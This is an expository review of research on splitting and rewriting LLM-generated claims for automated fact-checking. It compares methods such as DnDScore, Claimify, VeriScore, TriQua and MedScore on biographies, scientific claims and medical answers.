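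Wanner and colleagues built the molecular method into a complete fact-checker. They took biographies by 12 language models from the FActScore data, split them into very small claims and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each one using Gunjal and Durrett's two prompts. A small LLaMA model then checked the claims against the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject. In the 2024 preprint, rewriting raised the average FActScore from 33.00% to 45.97%, although the biographies and the number of claims stayed the same.

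Rewriting can also spread one error to other claims. In one of their illustrations, a biography calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting this sentence produces three claims: that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema, and that he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false, but rewriting adds the 1930s to the other two, so all three fail the fact-check.

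DnDScore, their own method, uses a single prompt to split a sentence into claims and write a short and a full version of each. The verifier receives the reference document and the full version as context, but judges only whether the short version is true. For example, it would read that Tarantino was an influential 1930s director but judge only "He was a director." Each verdict then applies to one piece of information, so it is still possible to tell which piece is wrong.

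This also protects a true claim from wrong context. For the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the short claim was "He began his wrestling career." The full version added that he was also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, which is another wrestler's name. The verifier rejected the full version when it judged the whole sentence, but accepted the short claim when it used DnDScore's prompt.

The verifier still has to work out how much of the context matters, and the prompt gives it no rule for doing so. It correctly ignored the wrestler's false name. But it needed the context for "She wrote for the school's newspaper", a claim about the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones. The context identified the school as Wesleyan University, which made the claim false, and the verifier rejected it. If it ignored "the footballer" in a claim about Ann Jansson's medal, it could wrongly accept the claim because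 a race walker of the same name won the medal.

### Does missing context make claims pass or fail?

Gunjal and Durrett worry most about false claims that pass because they match a namesake. Adding context should make those claims fail, but Wanner and colleagues found that it more often made claims pass. When the verifier judged the full version of a claim instead of the short one, 16.25% of verdicts changed from false to true and 3.26% from true to false. In nearly half of the changes to true, the full version had replaced a pronoun.

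This doesn't refute Gunjal and Durrett, because the verifier saw only the right person's page. Even so, some false claims passed. For example, the verifier accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" until the full version identified the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*, in which he wasn't the lead.

A verdict that changes to true doesn't always mean the checking has improved, because extra detail may make a weak verifier more lenient. In one example, the verifier rejected the claim that Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family, then accepted it when the rewritten claim called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Wanner and colleagues present this as a success. The original claim is true, but Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier accepted a sentence with an error in it.

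A higher score is therefore not the same as higher accuracy, and the preprint doesn't compare its scores with human verdicts. The same biographies received all of these scores:

| Claims that the verifier judges | Context beside the claim | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | None | 33.00% |
| Short claims | Original sentence | 41.53% |
| Molecular rewrites | None | 45.97% |
| Short claims | Molecular rewrites | 46.44% |
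| Claims split from an already rewritten sentence | None | 44.60% |
| Claims split from an already rewritten sentence | Rewritten sentence | 61.51% |

These scores can't all be right, and without human verdicts we can't tell which is closest. But showing the verifier the original sentence, without rewriting the claim, raised the score about two thirds as much as the molecular rewrites did, so a developer would want to try that first.

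Rewriting a sentence before splitting it can inflate the score with repeated facts. If every sentence about Tarantino first gains the phrase "an American filmmaker", the splitter extracts that fact from each one, and every copy counts as a supported claim. Filtering out duplicates lowered the score from 44.60% to 40.89%.

In their 2025 conference version, Wanner and colleagues add a second set of texts, answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. This helps because evidence is unusually easy to find for biographies with a known Wikipedia page.

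### Asking whether more context would change the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. One of their examples is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and reject it, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence.

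A claim can also leave out a name and still be clear enough to check. If a claim says "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount, only the US Supreme Court fits, so adding the name wouldn't change the result of the fact-check.

They therefore test a claim by what happens when a fact-checker uses it:

1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the source text allows. For John Smith, this adds the podcast and its topic.
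2. The fact-checker searches for evidence twice, once with the original claim and once with the full version.
3. A verifier checks whether each search found support for its own version. If the original claim has support, the verifier also checks whether the same evidence supports the full version.

The original claim fails the test if the two versions get different verdicts, unless the evidence found for the original supports both versions. In that case, the original passes because its shorter wording led to a better search.

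A claim can also fail when both versions have support. Suppose a sentence describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect." A search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. The verdict would be "supported" either way, but the evidence would be about the wrong man. A test based only on verdicts would miss this, which is another case of the shared-name problem.

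Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to claims from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers on a wide range of topics. They compared Claimify with SAFE's method, with VeriScore (the method of Song and colleagues) and with DnD, the joint splitting and rewriting step behind DnDScore. With Google Search as the source of evidence, the results were:

| Method | Passes the test | Only the original claim has support | Only the full version has support | Both have support, but from different evidence |
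|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 80.6% | 6.5% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| DnD | 78.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| VeriScore | 78.3% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| SAFE | 78.2% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Claimify's lead here is statistically significant but only about two percentage points. With Bing, its lead over VeriScore shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer significant. Also with Bing, Claimify passed about as often without its check for unclear sentences (80.9%) as with it (80.5%).

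The paper criticises the molecular method but doesn't include it in the comparison. The most similar method tested is DnD, because its prompt borrows Gunjal and Durrett's list of ambiguities. DnD did about as well as SAFE and VeriScore, but only 89.1% of its claims followed from the source text, the lowest rate of the four methods, compared with 96.6% for SAFE.

Gunjal and Durrett manually reviewed biographies of people with shared names and found that 76% of SAFE's rewrites were still ambiguous. On ordinary Copilot answers, 78.2% of SAFE's claims passed the test used here. The two studies measure different things, but the results fit the idea that most names in everyday text don't cause problems for a fact-checker.

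The table also shows that, when claims were checked against the open web, missing context made them wrongly pass slightly more often than wrongly fail, for all four methods. This differs from the DnDScore results and is closer to what Gunjal and Durrett feared, probably because a web search can find evidence about the wrong person or situation.

Some of those passes may be legitimate, though. The test uses the full version as its standard, and a full version can fail merely because no source mentions one of its details, which is the problem minimality is supposed to prevent. If a report confirms John Smith's position but doesn't mention the podcast, the test could wrongly count the original claim as missing necessary context. So the 6.5% to 7.4% in the second results column probably overestimates the harm.

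Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, doubts that rewriting helps much. The paper is about measuring how well a model splits claims, and its rewriting step uses Gunjal and Durrett's SIMPLE baseline instead of their molecular method. Huang argues that replacing "he" with an actor's name may not improve fact-checking when the retrieved passages already make the subject clear, and that rewriting mistakes could make it worse. The argument is reasonable, but the paper reports only how many claims the step edited (14,515), not how the edits affected accuracy.

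### Grading each piece of context separately

Names are only one kind of context. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments," the figure means little without its date and the area it covers, but including them means the claim can fail a fact-check because of either one.

*TriQua*, a paper from August 2026, proposes storing such a claim in parts. The core is a subject ("France"), a relation ("has a population of") and an object ("64.5 million"). Two labelled qualifiers hold the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. The verifier gets all the parts together, which makes clear what the figure refers to, and it marks any part that is wrong. The score is the fraction of distinct parts that are supported.

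Suppose the text also says that France is in Europe, and its only error is the year in the population claim. VeriScore would treat the text as two claims and score it 1/2. TriQua would count four parts (the location, the population, the year and the exclusion), score it 3/4, and show that the year was wrong.

That partial credit isn't always deserved. If France had 64.5 million people in some other year, the sentence is false as written and misleads anyone who relies on it for 2026. The three parts aren't independent facts in the way that a person's birthplace and profession are.

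The researchers compared the scores with human judgments on 157 ChatGPT biographies that annotators had already checked for FActScore. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, the average gap between TriQua's score and the human one was 0.0821, or about eight percentage points. The gap was 0.0895 for VeriScore and 0.0847 for RefChecker, which uses three-part facts without qualifiers. TriQua had the smallest gap with each of the five models they tried.

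The gain seems to come from the partial credit. When the researchers scored each TriQua fact as a whole, the gap grew to 0.0920, slightly worse than VeriScore's. But the human scores were fractions of atomic facts, so a measure that counts small parts has a built-in advantage in this test.

*TriQua* cites the molecular method but doesn't compare against it, and qualifiers may not solve the problem of shared names. TriQua's rules normally make a general property of a person a separate fact, so "Ann Jansson is a footballer" would stand alone, and the claim about the medal would probably identify her only by name. Testing on the biographies wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the verifier took its evidence from the subject's own Wikipedia article.

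Another of the paper's experiments raises the question of whether to split claims at all. On short claims supplied with evidence, the main model's F1 score (a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms) was 86.22 when it checked each claim whole, 85.91 with TriQua's splitting and 83.63 with VeriScore's. A second model lost about four points with TriQua. Huang found a similar drop. The strongest of seven verifiers had reached 74.7% accuracy on whole claims in 2024 work by Tang, Laban and Durrett, but only 72.4% when Huang's model split the claims first.

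Checking a claim without splitting it avoids the need to restore lost context, but this only works for short claims. A single verdict on a whole biography would be useless. Smaller claims may also help a search engine find evidence, though neither experiment tested this.

### Scientific claims

Outside biographies, the missing context is often a method, a dataset or a condition. *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested rewriting on claims from research papers about language processing. GPT-4 produced 7,033 claims from 597 papers, including false ones that it wrote by contradicting a paper's findings. It then rewrote 3,615 of them, using prompts adapted from Gunjal and Durrett. One claim was that language models may have degraded because language has changed in recent years. The rewrite specified pre-trained models and social media.

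In their main comparison, four models judged the same claims before and after rewriting, each with six different amounts of supporting material. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 cases and fell in seven, which is more mixed than their statement that rewriting "consistently improves performance across models and configurations".

| Model | Claim alone: before → after | With the paper's abstract: before → after |
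|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.6% → 61.6% | 79.4% → 80.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 56.5% → 61.7% | 84.7% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.1% → 59.8% | 77.7% → 75.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.6% → 69.8% | 82.8% → 83.4% |

Rewriting the claims helped all four models when they saw only the claim. When they also saw the abstract, two improved slightly and two got worse, perhaps because the abstract already contained the context that rewriting adds. In a separate test with claims alone, the small Gemma-3-4B model fell from 67.3% to 53.4%, while the larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 71.2% to 74.1%.

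Even the gains are hard to attribute to rewriting alone. The model that rewrote the claims had access to each paper's title and abstract, so its rewrites could include information the verifier otherwise lacked. Maab and Yamagishi also attached a description of the subject and a disambiguation label to every rewritten claim. A fairer comparison would have given the original claims the same labels.

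### Medical advice

Medical answers are harder still, because much of the advice is conditional. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that if some tests are rare or uncommon, a doctor may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's splitter turns this into "The tests are rare", which the original presents only as a possibility, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition. Replacing "they" with the doctor's name wouldn't fix either claim.

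MedScore keeps the condition when it first splits the sentence. Its prompt describes the common mistakes, gives eight medical examples and supplies the surrounding text. The researchers tested it on 300 patient questions from Reddit, with doctors' answers that a language model had expanded. Two annotators then labelled every claim from three of those answers:

| Method | Claims extracted | Valid claims |
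|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 |

Three answers is a small sample, but the difference between 19% and 72% valid is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of VeriScore's claims were valid, but it extracted far fewer, and none from 14.67% of the 300 answers. A fact-checker that used it would miss a lot of medical advice.

Huang and colleagues also ran DnDScore's rewriting on these answers and judged most of the resulting claims invalid. In one of their examples, the rewritten claim is about the importance of keeping "your wrist, specifically the one that is swollen, elevated". In another, "I spoke to your doctor" becomes "I spoke to the doctor responsible for your care." Both rewrites identify someone or something more precisely, as a biography might require, but no medical source could confirm what was said to this patient. The useful claim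 is the general one that raising a swollen wrist reduces the swelling.

In the published version, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) report that MedScore also works outside medicine without special tuning, but they recommend adapting each step to the subject because the scores vary widely. In the preprint, for example, when the verifier checked the Reddit answers against medical literature, the average score was 45.29% with FActScore's claims and 62.96% with MedScore's.
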